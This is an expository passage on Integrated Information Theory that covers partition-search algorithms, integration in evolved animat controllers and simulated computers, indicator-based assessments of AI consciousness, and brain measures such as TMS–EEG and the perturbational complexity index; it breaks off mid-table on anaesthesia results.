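Small groups within such a network can have a higher φ_s than the whole. Suppose that all 200 units are on, and that each is on at the next step with probability 0.1 plus 0.8 times the share of the other units that are on now, so each stays on with probability 0.9. By the formulas, any two of these units have a φ_s of about 0.002 ibits, at least 70 times that of the whole network. The whole network is therefore not a complex, even though every unit affects every other.

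A large network can be a complex only if its units are nearly deterministic at the grain of the analysis. The calculation doesn't rule out a high φ_s for the same network described as fewer, larger and more reliable units.

### Searches that exploit submodularity

Much faster searches exist for some other measures of loss. They rely on a property called submodularity. Let f(S) be the loss from separating a set of units S from the rest. The loss is submodular if, for any two sets S and T,

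f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)

This means that adding a unit to a small set raises the loss at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. If f is also symmetric, so that S and its complement have the same loss, Queyranne's algorithm finds the best division into two parts:

1. Start a set with any unit. Keep adding the unit u for which the loss of the enlarged set, minus the loss of u alone, is lowest.
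2. Take the last two units added, t and u. Submodularity guarantees that no division between t and u has a smaller loss than splitting off u alone, so record that loss.
3. Merge t and u into one unit, because all the divisions still to be considered keep them together.
4. Repeat until one unit remains. The smallest recorded loss is the minimum.

The number of losses to compute grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. For 64 units it is 87,423, compared with about 9 × 10¹⁸ possible divisions.

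Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, applied the algorithm to mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state of one part reduces uncertainty about the state of the other. They proved that information loss measured this way is submodular, so the algorithm finds the partition with exactly the minimal loss. They confirmed this by exhaustive search for systems of up to 16 units. With 40 units, the algorithm takes about a second, while they estimate that an exhaustive search would take 123 days. With 1,000 units, the algorithm took 2.7 hours.

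Mutual information is a poor substitute for φ_s, because two parts can share information without affecting each other. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2017) therefore tests the algorithm on two measures closer to IIT. Both compare a system's recorded past and present with the best approximation that leaves out certain interactions between the parts. Geometric integrated information leaves out only influences over time, while stochastic interaction also leaves out correlations within the present.

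Neither measure is submodular, so the algorithm might miss the minimum. Kitazono and colleagues tested it on simulated networks of 14 units, which are small enough to search exhaustively. It always found the minimum for stochastic interaction. For geometric integrated information, it always succeeded in randomly wired networks but missed the minimum in about 3% of networks made of two unconnected halves.

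They regard these errors as unimportant for estimating the amount of integration, because the losses were close to the minimum. But the errors matter for deciding whether a network is one system. The true minimum partition separated the two halves with no loss, while the algorithm split off a single unit with some loss. Anyone relying on the algorithm's result would have counted two independent systems as one.

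### Dividing the loss by the size of the parts

For each cut, IIT 4.0 divides the loss by the number of possible connections the cut affects. Kitazono and colleagues point out that this kind of division can destroy submodularity. They note that even mutual information is no longer submodular after the adjustment used in an earlier version of IIT.

In *Information integration in large brain networks*, Toker and Sommer (2019) divided geometric integrated information by the entropy of the part with less entropy, which favours parts of similar size. With this normalization, Queyranne's algorithm usually missed the minimum and often split off a single unit.

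They proposed spectral clustering instead, which divides a network into groups of similar size with weak links between them. They first turn the correlations between recorded signals into link strengths. They then remove the weakest links at many thresholds and cluster each resulting network. They compute the divided loss for each proposed division and keep the division with the lowest value. The number of proposed divisions does not depend on the network's size. The method assumes that the minimum partition follows the borders between groups with correlated activity.

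The table compares these methods on data for which the researchers could find the true minimum by exhaustive search. The electrode recordings come from the cortex of macaque monkeys.

| Search | Loss minimised | Data | True minimum found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queyranne | geometric, not divided | 100 sets of 14 electrodes | 100% |
| Queyranne | geometric, divided | 100 simulated networks of 14 or 16 units | 3% |
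| Queyranne | geometric, divided | 224 sets of 14 electrodes | 18% |
| Spectral clustering | geometric, divided | 100 simulated networks of 14 or 16 units | 95% |
| Spectral clustering | geometric, divided | 224 sets of 14 electrodes | 50% |

Different brains do not explain the drop from 100% to 18%, since both studies recorded from a monkey called Chibi, and Queyranne's algorithm found the divided minimum in only 16% of Chibi's electrode sets. An algorithm's success with one loss is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with φ_s.

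Toker and Sommer also simulated networks of 50 to 300 units and cut each into two unconnected halves, so that they knew the correct partition. The partition they found always had nearly the same loss as the correct one, but it closely resembled the correct one in 37 of 40 networks with 50 units and only 10 of 40 with 300. Several very different partitions can have nearly the same loss, so a method may estimate the loss well but find the wrong partition.

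The same uncertainty affects the result for the monkeys' left cortex. In both animals, spectral clustering separated sensory areas at the back from association areas at the front. But for one of them, Chibi, a slower random search found two other divisions with slightly lower losses, which did not resemble the first division or each other.

Their clearest result on feedback comes from 950 simulated networks of 100 oscillators, all with the same number of two-way connections. Integrated information was higher in networks with short paths between units (a correlation of 0.91) and lower in networks with distinct modules (−0.90). Since the amount of feedback wiring was constant, the differences came from its arrangement. This agrees with the results for φ_s in small networks, although the measure is different.

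### Why these divisions may not match the minimum partition

The measures based on recordings average over the states a system happens to visit, while φ_s describes one state and relies on interventions. Like the recorded measure described earlier, these measures can be positive without feedback. For the noisy "or" pair, they would be positive even when φ_s is zero for the current state.

Another difference is that these studies searched only for divisions into two parts, because searching for more takes much longer. With Queyranne's algorithm, the time to search for k parts grows as the number of units to the power 3(k – 1). IIT 4.0 allows any number of parts, and the minimum partition may have more than two.

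In an example from Tanabe's proof for rings, the minimum partition divides a ring of 70 units into three arcs, of 20, 20 and 30 units. It removes two of the three connections between the arcs and affects 2,800 possible connections. No division into two parts can affect more than 2,450.

If all the ring's connections are equally reliable, a search limited to two parts finds the wrong division but still gives the right φ_s because of the tie rule. If their reliabilities differ slightly, there is no tie, so the search selects a cut that removes only the weakest connection and gives about half the true φ_s.

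### Bidirectional cores in connectomes

A search can also work directly on a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain. In *Bidirectionally connected cores in a mouse connectome*, Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi (2022) look for groups of regions with strong connections in both directions. For any division of a group into two parts, they add up the connection weights between the parts in each direction and take the smaller sum. The group's weakest division is the one with the lowest value, which is also the group's strength. A core is a group that is stronger than every larger group containing it.

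To find all the cores, they divide the network at its weakest point, divide each part in the same way, and continue until only single regions remain. For N regions, they evaluate N − 1 groups instead of nearly 2ᴺ. They can skip the other groups because any group with members on both sides of a division contains only some of the connections that cross that division. Such a group can't be stronger than the larger group they divided, so it can't be a core.

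The method is exact and can handle thousands of regions, but the same reasoning fails for φ_s. In the uniform network of 200 units, any two units have a higher φ_s than the whole network, even if they are on opposite sides of its minimum partition. Searching only within each side would miss the pairs that cross the partition.

In the mouse connectome, every region has connections in both directions with the rest of the brain, so checking for missing feedback can't exclude any region. The search for cores does distinguish between regions. The strongest cores contained parts of the cerebral cortex and thalamus, as well as the claustrum (a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex), but not the cerebellum. People can remain conscious after severe damage to the cerebellum. When the researchers ignored the direction of connections, the cores no longer matched the regions they considered essential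 to consciousness.

This comparison suggests that two-way connectivity is more informative than the total strength of connections. Kitazono and colleagues call the cores complexes, but the comparison doesn't show that they are complexes in IIT's sense. The cores can lie inside one another, which exclusion forbids, and a single region can't be a core. The measure also doesn't depend on what the regions compute or on their state. It gives rings of 2 and 100 equally weighted units the same strength, but at a reliability of 0.75 the rings' φ_s values are 0.658 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ ibits.

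Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025) applied the same search to human brain activity in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*. They used functional MRI scans of 352 people, at rest and during seven tasks, and divided each brain into 232 regions. They estimated the influence of one region on another by measuring how much the first region's past activity improved predictions of the second region's activity, compared with predictions from the second region's past alone. They then kept only the strongest links.

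The central cores consisted mainly of cortical regions and were associated with sensory and motor functions. Strong cores also tended to contain regions where electrical stimulation changes what people perceive, but the researchers caution that this result is not statistically robust.

These cores are a weaker guide to φ_s than the mouse cores are, because their links come from predictions, not known connections, and so may reflect shared causes. The scans were also 0.72 seconds apart, longer than the time steps at which Tononi expected integrated information to peak. Even an exact search of such a network may therefore find borders that don't exist at the grain that matters in IIT.

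## Are recurrent neural controllers integrated?

A brain is too large for its integration to be computed exactly, but a network of about ten units is small enough, and it can control a simple simulated agent called an animat. An animat has sensors that respond to a simulated world, motors that move the animat, and hidden units between the sensors and motors. Researchers have evolved many of these controllers and computed their integration, so we can check how often a successful controller with feedback is also integrated.

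A computer program evolves the controllers. It scores every animat in a population on a task, copies the more successful ones more often, and makes random changes to the copies. These changes can add a connection, remove one, or alter what a unit computes. Nobody chooses the wiring, so loops appear and persist only through chance and selection.

### Finding doors in a maze

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, evolved animats to cross a maze of parallel walls with one door in each. In every doorway, a sensor showed whether the next door was to the right. The signal vanished when the animat left the doorway, so to use it, the animat had to store one bit until it reached the next wall. Each controller had 12 slightly noisy on/off units (six sensors, four hidden units and two motors). The team ran the evolution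 64 times, for 50,000 generations each.

They measured integration with a version of the 2008 measure, averaged over the states each animat passed through. Across the 64 runs, animats that navigated better tended to have higher Φ in their main complex, the set of units with the highest Φ (rank correlation 0.94).

The correlation shows that successful animats combined information from several units, which a feedforward network can also do. It doesn't show that good controllers are integrated in the current sense. The main complex usually contained only sensors and motors, and occasionally the memory unit. Since the sensors take their states from the maze and not from the other units, these sets aren't strongly connected and would have a φ_s of zero. The measure used in the correlation, like others based on recorded activity, can be positive without feedback.

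Edlund and colleagues describe two of the evolved controllers in detail. The better one reached 88% of the maximum score, compared with 93% for a controller they wrote by hand. It stored the door signal in a hidden unit connected to itself, and its central navigation circuit was feedforward. The other had a loop between a hidden unit and both motors and reached only 74%. Two examples can't establish a trend, but the first shows that a task can require memory without requiring a loop between units.

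Such a memory unit may be integrated only part of the time. Suppose it keeps its state with probability 0.9 while the door sensor is off, and turns off with probability 0.9 while the sensor is on, whatever state it was in. By the 2026 formulas, the unit alone has a φ_s of about 0.15 ibits while the sensor is off. While the sensor is on, the unit's present state doesn't affect its next one, so its φ_s is zero. The unit can therefore be a complex only while the sensor is off.

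Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the maze experiment with 126 runs of 60,000 generations. Within single runs, the correlation between Φ and performance varied widely and averaged 0.69. The pattern was clearer for the minimum Φ found at each level of performance, which rose as performance improved. Many animats had far more Φ than this minimum but performed no better.

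Joshi and colleagues also tested whether selection was responsible. After 45,000 generations of normal evolution, the best animat scored about 91% and the highest Φ was 1.57 bits. They then chose parents at random, and within 1,000 generations the best score fell to 0.03% and Φ to 0.12 bits. Selection for navigation had therefore maintained whatever the measure captures. However, they used the same kind of measure as the earlier study, which can be positive without feedback, so the minimum Φ isn't a minimum amount of feedback. Neither study reports how many successful controllers had loops but little integration, and for the same reason this kind of measure couldn't settle that question.

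### Catching blocks

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, used the 2014 version of Φ, which has one-way cuts, so their results bear more directly on feedback. Their animats stood at the bottom of a small world and had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. The blocks drifted sideways as they fell, and each animat had only two sensors, with a gap between them. Its controller had eight deterministic units, four of them hidden. The sensors could not receive feedback from other units and the motors could not send it, so only hidden units could form a complex.

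There were four tasks, each with 50 evolutionary runs of 60,000 generations. A perfect score meant 128 correct trials out of 128.

| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Runs that ended with a perfect score | Perfect controllers with Φ of zero | Best score with Φ of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 6 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 0 | – | 96.1% |
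| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 0 | – | 89.8% |

In all seven of the perfect zero-Φ controllers in Task 1, two hidden units each acted on themselves but did not form a loop with each other. Five of the six in Task 2 had the same wiring. So at least 12 of the 35 perfect controllers had feedback and a working memory but no integration under the 2014 measure.

Some of the integrated controllers were only weakly integrated. One perfect controller in Task 1 had an average Φ of 0.10, whereas the best controller in Task 4 averaged 1.13. In that Task 4 controller, the complex contained all three evolved hidden units in some states and only two in others, so its borders changed during the task.

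Evolution could also remove integration. In one Task 1 run, an early improvement came with a rise in Φ, but about 4,600 generations later the controller lost its integration and its score jumped. In another run, the controller reached 87.5% without any complex, then formed one shortly before it reached a perfect score.

### Why memory can favour integration

The four tasks differ in how much an animat must remember. In Task 1, only the large block can cover both sensors at once, so the animat can sometimes recognise it from a single moment. It needs memory mainly to tell which way the block is moving. In Task 2, neither block can cover both sensors, so the animat also needs memory to recognise a block's size. In Task 4, it has to combine information from at least three moments.

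Average Φ was higher in Tasks 2, 3 and 4 than in Task 1. The average correlation between Φ and performance within runs rose from 0.11 in Task 1 to 0.50 in Task 4. All eight Task 4 runs that scored above 90% produced an integrated controller. The share of perfect controllers with zero Φ fell from 7 of 13 in Task 1 to 6 of 22 in Task 2, but this is weaker evidence, because an exact test gives a probability of about 0.16 that chance alone would produce a difference this large.

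The number of hidden units helps explain the trend. Without loops, four hidden units can hold an input for at most four steps, by passing it along a chain. A unit that acts on itself can hold one bit for longer. Loops between units let the network store combinations of past inputs and update them together. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) similarly attribute the success of high-Φ animats to the larger number of mechanisms that fit into the same units and connections.

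Integration is therefore an advantage only when units or time are limited. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that a controller with zero Φ could solve any of these tasks if it had enough of both. Memory does not require integration, although it favours integration when a network has to be small.

Evolution may also have found integrated controllers more often in some tasks because random changes find a solution more easily when more versions of it exist. Among the perfect animats in Task 1, those with positive Φ had 341 different transition tables, while those with zero Φ had 60. In Task 2, the numbers were 920 and 235. If this explanation is right, some of the integration that evolved is a by-product of how many such networks there are, and not an advantage in the task itself.

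### The share of the work that the body does

The shape and movement of an agent's body can reduce what its controller has to do, as when a walker's legs swing forward under their own weight. Researchers call this morphological computation. In *How Morphological Computation Shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents* (2021), Carlotta Langer and Nihat Ay calculated the best behaviour for simple simulated agents with different bodies and found that the more the body contributed, the less integration the controller needed.

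*Outsourcing Control Requires Control Complexity* (2024) studies agents that learn, and finds that an agent first needs a sufficiently complex controller to discover how to use its body well. A controller's integration at one moment may therefore reflect how much the agent has learned as well as how hard the task is.

The block-catching experiments support the first of these findings by a different method. In Task 1, Albantakis and colleagues disabled one of the two sensors. The animats could no longer recognise a large block from a single moment's input, and they evolved higher Φ than animats with both sensors. Disabling one motor also raised Φ, because an animat then had to coordinate its movements over several steps. The blocks were the same in every case, so the difference in Φ came from the animats' bodies.

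A controller may also have to deal with other agents. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* reports that animats had the highest Φ under conditions that included evolving in medium-sized groups, and significantly lower Φ in two conditions where success didn't depend on interacting with others.

None of this makes the body or the other agents part of the complex. They only change which controllers succeed.

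### Agents that predict their observations

The animats evolved to score well on a task. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024, later revised) asked whether integration grows when an agent learns to predict what it will observe. In active inference, an agent uses an internal model of its world to interpret observations and choose actions. It tries to minimise free energy, which in this experiment is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the observation it then made, so a bad prediction has a high free energy.

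Their agents moved around a track and used two sensors to detect walls. Each agent's model had two, three or four on/off internal nodes, and each node's next state could depend on the present states of all the nodes. For each size, they trained 1,000 agents for 50,000 steps and analysed the second half of training. They compared free energy with four measures of integration, including Φ from the 2014 version of the theory and φ_s and Φ from the 2023 version.

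Free energy was most strongly related to a measure called Φ_T, which adds up how much each node's next state depends on the other nodes. In agents with four nodes, Φ_T was clearly higher when free energy was lower. The relationship between free energy and the 2014 Φ was weaker. The correlation between φ_s in each state and how surprising the current observation was came out at about zero.

Φ_T, the measure most closely related to prediction, doesn't require feedback. Like the 2004 and 2008 measures, it can be positive for a feedforward pair. φ_s does require feedback, and it showed almost no relationship to prediction. Langer and colleagues conclude that prediction may be related to information integration in general without being related to the amount of consciousness in IIT's sense.

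Good prediction also didn't guarantee good behaviour. A few agents had very low free energy but almost never stayed off the walls. An agent stuck against a wall can easily predict that it will still be touching the wall at the next step.

The networks in this study are the agents' internal models, which are sets of probabilities inside a simulation. The results describe how integrated a physical network built with those probabilities would be, not how integrated the computer that ran the simulation was. The same is true of all the animat studies.

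### Which results depend on determinism

The 2026 revision automatically gives deterministic systems a φ_s of zero. This doesn't apply to the maze controllers, which were noisy, or to the active inference agents, which learned probabilities that stay between 0 and 1. The revision could still lower the φ_s of agents whose models had become nearly certain. The maze controllers would need a new calculation under any current version of the theory, because their published values come from a measure that doesn't test for feedback.

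The block-catching controllers were deterministic. Once the sensors and all other units outside a candidate system are fixed in their current states, the next state of every set of hidden units is certain, so under the revision every such set has a φ_s of zero. At the level of single units, none of these animats would contain a complex, and the revision would remove the main contrast between the 22 perfect controllers with positive Φ and the 13 without it.

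The remaining difference is in wiring, since the 22 integrated controllers have loops between hidden units and the modular ones don't. To recover a difference in φ_s, researchers would have to add noise to the units and recompute every value. Adding noise to the finished controllers would be simpler, but it could spoil their performance. Repeating the evolution with noisy units would be better, although it might produce different controllers.

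Even the 2023 measure could reclassify some of these controllers. It allows a single self-connected unit to be a complex, which the 2014 measure did not. A network with positive Φ under the 2014 measure can also have a φ_s of zero under the 2023 measure, as Hanson and Walker's AND/OR network does. We can therefore be sure of the count of 12 successful controllers with feedback and no integration only if it refers to each controller as a whole.

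### Loops in the program and loops in the chip

Engineers usually train recurrent networks on digital computers. At each step, the program multiplies the units' previous activity by a table of connection weights, adds the new input and stores the result for the next step. A wiring diagram of the network's units and connections would therefore contain a loop.

The computer stores each unit's activity and each connection as numbers in memory. The same arithmetic circuits compute the next activity of one group of units after another, so the chip's wiring doesn't follow the diagram. An arrow from unit 5 to unit 9 need not correspond to any wire.

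The chip still has loops when it runs a feedforward network. On the same computer, that network uses the same memory and arithmetic circuits as a recurrent one, including circuits that store a bit by feeding their outputs back into themselves. As with the coin counters, integration depends on these physical circuits and not on whether the program loops.

### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested this point in *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness*. They designed a simple computer of 117 units to simulate a target system of four units, P, Q, R and S. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues summarise the analysis and describe their next steps in a 2025 research proposal, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*.

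The computer works in a cycle:

1. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation.
2. Other registers hold the program, which encodes the target's transition table.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several signals, combines the data with the program to find the next state.
4. Buffer units hold the result until a clock allows the data registers to change.

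One cycle takes eight updates of the computer's units. After each cycle, the data registers hold the state the target would have reached, so the two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

The target is a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero and divides into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. This is true even though the computer has feedback, with signals passing from the data registers through the multiplexer and the buffers and back to the registers. According to Marshall and colleagues, this holds across the computer's states.

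The design suggests why. A clock normally sends signals to the rest of a computer and receives nothing back. If this one does the same, the 117 units aren't strongly connected, so φ_s is zero for the whole. The remaining units do include a path from the buffers back to the data registers, but it has no effect while the clock keeps the registers from changing.

The multiplexer has a similar effect, because most of the influences through it are absent in any one state. A full table for four deterministic units has 16 rows of four bits, or 64 bits. The simulation's current state selects only one row, so changing any of the other 60 bits would not alter the next result. Marshall and colleagues also refer to bottlenecks, where many signals pass through a few units. These prevent a large complex from forming. They also make the analysis practical, since the computer has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ sets of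 units to consider, too many to test one by one.

Findlay and colleagues then programmed the computer to simulate a new target with units W, X, Y and Z. This target followed Rule 110, which updates each unit based on its own state and its neighbours' states. The new target's causal structure differed greatly from the first target's, but the computer's remained simple and much the same. So what the computer simulated had little influence on its own causal structure, as analysed using IIT.

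The first half of this comparison needs to be redone. Both the computer and its target were deterministic, so under the 2026 revision the target, like the computer, has a φ_s of zero at the level of single units. Marshall and colleagues accept the need for some indeterminism and plan to add it to both the targets and the computers they study. The computer's φ_s would still be zero as long as some part of it only sends or only receives.

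The revision gives a separate reason to expect almost no integration in ordinary chips. Engineers design digital circuits to make as few errors as possible. If a set of units has a one-in-a-trillion chance of departing from its specified next state, its differentiation is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² ibits, and φ_s can't be higher than that, however the units are connected. Reliability alone therefore keeps φ_s close to zero at the level of individual circuits, though a coarser description might leave more alternatives.

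### Larger computers and other hardware

Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer would give the same result. A designer could extend the 117-unit computer to simulate any target, and the larger version would keep the features that divide it. They conclude that standard digital computers do not support a complex with high Φ, whatever programs they run.

This argument relies on how modern processors are designed, since nobody has computed φ_s for one. Real chips contain billions of components, many of which work in parallel in ways that the small computer's do not. Showing that every such chip has the same bottlenecks would take a separate analysis. Elsewhere in the proposal, Marshall and colleagues write more cautiously that the functions computers perform do not make them conscious, but that it is still an open question whether the physical causal structure of some computers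 could.

The 2023 measure implies that there are 24 very simple experiences in the small computer, one for each complex, so the analysis doesn't rule out all consciousness in the computer. The measure also implies that none of these experiences belongs to the computer as a whole or has anything to do with the system that the computer simulates.

Other hardware could give a different result. Neuromorphic chips have physical units that work in parallel and send signals to each other directly, somewhat as neurons do, so a recurrent network on such a chip can have loops in the hardware that match the loops in its diagram. Marshall and colleagues plan to model a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a simple target. They consider three possible results: the chip could have almost no causal structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to the target, or a rich structure that resembles the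 target's.

The features that make these chips promising also make them hard to analyse. Without bottlenecks, the calculation has fewer shortcuts and may have to cover the whole network. But researchers can work out a chip's transition probabilities from its design, which is an advantage over brains. Marshall and colleagues also mention quantum computers, whose states naturally include alternatives, but leave these for later work. They report no φ_s for either kind of machine in the proposal, so for now these are only possibilities.

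### Recurrence as an indicator of consciousness

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assess machines differently in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Their working assumption is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. They use several scientific theories to derive 14 indicators, which are properties that would make an AI system a more likely candidate for consciousness. They leave out IIT because it is incompatible with their assumption.

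One of the indicators, from recurrent processing theory, is that a system's input modules use algorithmic recurrence, meaning that an operation in the program takes its own earlier results as input. It doesn't matter which circuits carry out the operation. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and colleagues again use indicators from existing theories, and treat them as evidence that should raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious, rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

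The two approaches can therefore disagree about the same machine:

| System | Recurrence in the program | Result under IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network on a conventional computer | no | no large complex, if the small computer is representative |
| Recurrent network on the same computer | yes | the same |
| Recurrent network on a neuromorphic chip | yes | not yet computed |

Changing the program alters the answer in the middle column but not in the last one, and changing the chip can do the reverse. The two columns concern different loops, so someone unsure which assumption is right can't combine the columns by counting recurrence twice.

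The indicator approach is more practical because researchers can inspect a program, whereas they can't feasibly compute φ_s for any large chip. But being easy to measure doesn't make an indicator relevant. If consciousness depends on physical causes as IIT claims, running a recurrent program on a conventional computer provides no evidence of consciousness. Butlin and colleagues' method depends on their starting assumption, just as Findlay and colleagues' analysis depends on IIT.

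### Objections to judging the hardware alone

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the claim that human-level AI on conventional hardware would necessarily lack consciousness. He uses variations of a well-known thought experiment in which artificial devices replace a person's neurons one at a time, each responding just as the original neuron did. The person behaves as before and still describes the same experiences.

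Under IIT, replacing neurons with artificial devices can leave the complex unchanged if each device is a separate unit with the same connections as the neuron it replaces, because the causal structure between the units can stay the same. A difficulty arises if a conventional computer gradually takes over the neurons' work, because at some point the original complex will shrink or break up although the person says that nothing has changed. The change could be sudden, since under exclusion a tiny difference in φ_s can move the borders of a complex.

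A defender can accept this result. In IIT, reports aren't what makes a system conscious, so a system could keep producing them after the experience has gone. But this creates a problem about self-knowledge, a tension in the theory that Shanahan also raises. If the computer would produce the same words for the same functional reasons, it is harder to explain how a person's words could express knowledge of experience. The defender has to say that people know their experience directly and that their reports happen to be reliable because of how human brains work.

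Marshall and colleagues suggest that this reliability exists because evolution may have made function and experience go together in humans, and they cite the block-catching animats in support. The animat results give this idea only limited support, because more than a third of the perfect controllers in the two easier tasks had a Φ of zero. They do support the narrower claim that selection can favour integration when a task is hard and units are scarce, as they are in a brain that has to save space and energy.

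A functionalist can also object that the computer does contain the target's causal structure, at a coarser grain. If an investigator changes P′ at the start of a cycle, then eight updates later the four data registers will have changed just as P, Q, R and S would have. If we treat those registers as the units and eight updates as one time step, their transition table is the same as the target's. It seems arbitrary to count the target as one system but not the registers.

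Marshall and colleagues reply that the computer still fails to reproduce the target's causal structure at coarser grains, because the groups integrated enough to count as larger units do not match the parts that carry the simulation. The shared circuits are also an obstacle, because the same multiplexer helps determine the next state of both P and Q, which have separate mechanisms in the target. The multiplexer therefore can't belong separately to each of them.

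This reply is consistent and doesn't depend on whether the parts are biological. But it relies on IIT's rules about what can count as a unit, which a functionalist has no independent reason to accept. The registers respond to interventions in the right way, and for many scientific purposes that is enough to make a higher-level description causal. The disagreement is therefore about whether a pattern of causes and effects is enough for consciousness, or whether each part of the pattern also needs its own physical mechanism.

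## Does the brain keep its feedback when integration fails?

Nobody has computed φ_s for a brain, because no experimenter can set billions of neurons to chosen states. Neuroscientists use stand-ins, such as how far the response to a magnetic pulse spreads, or how well the past activity of several regions predicts their future activity. Sleep and anaesthesia are useful test cases because they can remove consciousness within minutes while the fibres between brain areas stay in place. If the signs of integration fade under these conditions, wiring alone can't account for them. But an intact fibre may carry no signal, so intact wiring doesn't show that feedback is still active.

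### A magnetic pulse in waking and in sleep

Massimini and colleagues (2005), in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, tested how activity in one part of the cortex affects the rest. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a brief magnetic pulse from a coil on the scalp, to make the neurons beneath the coil fire, and recorded the response with scalp electrodes (EEG). According to *Eyes Open on Sleep and Wake*, the target was the right premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. They recorded during quiet wakefulness, the first stage of sleep and non-REM sleep.

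In waking, the stimulated area responded after about 15 milliseconds, and a series of waves then moved to connected areas several centimetres away. In non-REM sleep, the first response was stronger, but it died out quickly and did not leave the area. *Global field synchronization reveals rapid eye movement sleep as most synchronized brain state in the human EEG* summarises such experiments. The response spreads for up to 300 milliseconds in waking, but stays local and lasts less than 150 milliseconds in early non-REM sleep. In REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, the response falls between the two. Sleepers don't respond to the outside world in either stage, so responsiveness alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the stages.

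The wiring is the same in all these states. The expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* explains that in waking, the distant areas send activity back to the stimulated cortex, which most likely contributes to the later waves. Those waves disappear at sleep onset. The experiment therefore shows a loss of spreading activity in a brain that keeps its feedback connections but probably not its feedback signals.

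The proposed mechanism is bistability, in which cortical neurons alternate between active and silent periods during deep sleep. A pulse makes them fire together briefly and then stop for a fraction of a second, which interrupts the chain of causes and effects. IIT's proponents argue that this breaks down integrated information even though the cortex remains active.

A pair of model units shows that such silences could remove integration completely. Suppose that a unit that is off turns on with probability 0.75 if the other unit is on and 0.25 if it is off, as in Tanabe's pair. But a unit that is on turns off with probability 0.95, whatever the other unit does. By the formulas, φ_s is zero in all four states:

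- If a unit is on, the other's signal makes no difference to what it does next, so a cut can remove that signal without any loss.
- If both units are off, the cause that the pair specifies is that both were on and fell silent, which would have been just as likely without their connections.

Yet each unit can still turn the other on, so signals keep travelling in both directions. The zero value of φ_s depends on the units being completely insensitive to each other during the silence. If a unit that is on still responds slightly to the other, φ_s can be slightly above zero. Real neurons may not be completely insensitive, and the recordings can't show whether they are.

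### The perturbational complexity index

The response in deep sleep stays local at some stimulation sites, but at others, according to the TMS–EEG review, a large slow wave spreads across the cortex. If researchers measured only how far the response spread, they would count this wave as a sign of integration, although many areas might just be doing the same thing at once.

Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, proposed a measure that also takes variety into account, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers compute it in four steps:

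1. They stimulate the cortex with magnetic pulses and record the EEG.
2. From the EEG, they estimate which parts of the cortex responded at each moment.
3. They write the result as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each part of the cortex and a column for each moment.
4. They compress the table with the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which finds repeated patterns, and adjust the result so that they can compare recordings.

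A local response compresses well because most of the table is zeros, and a uniform wave compresses well because its rows are alike, so both give a low PCI. PCI is high only when the response is widespread and differs from place to place.

Casali and colleagues found values from 0.19 to 0.31 in brain-injured patients whom doctors judged unconscious. Patients in a minimally conscious state, who show limited or inconsistent signs of awareness, had values from 0.32 to 0.49. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were aware but almost completely paralysed, had values from 0.51 to 0.62. A threshold of 0.31 separates the unconscious patients from the rest, but the highest value in the unconscious group is only 0.01 below the lowest value in the minimally conscious group.

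Doctors can also misjudge whether patients who can't communicate are conscious. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) therefore validated PCI on 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious before applying it to patients who could not.

Like IIT's test, PCI relies on intervention as well as observation, but it does not test for feedback. If the stimulated area sent signals through many branching pathways with different delays, and none of them led back, the response could be long and varied, so PCI would be high even though φ_s was zero. A low PCI doesn't establish a φ_s of zero either, because the index describes the response to pulses at particular sites, and measuring it doesn't involve searching for a cut that makes no difference.

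### Anaesthesia in four species

Anaesthesia allows researchers to remove and restore responsiveness on a schedule. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, compared functional MRI scans of humans, two species of monkey and mice, awake and under various drugs. Their measure, Φ_R, applies to a pair of regions, X and Y:

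Φ_R = I(X and Y together) – I(X alone) – I(Y alone) + R

Each I is the information that past activity gives about future activity. The first three terms are the recorded measure described earlier. If both regions carry the same information, that measure subtracts it twice and can be negative. Adding R, the information that the regions share in both the past and the future, corrects this. Luppi and colleagues averaged Φ_R over all pairs of regions.

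They also computed the uncorrected measure and causal density, which adds up how much each region's past helps predict the other's future. The table shows what happened to each average under anaesthesia.

| Species | Number | Φ_R | Uncorrected measure | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15 | fell | no clear change | fell |
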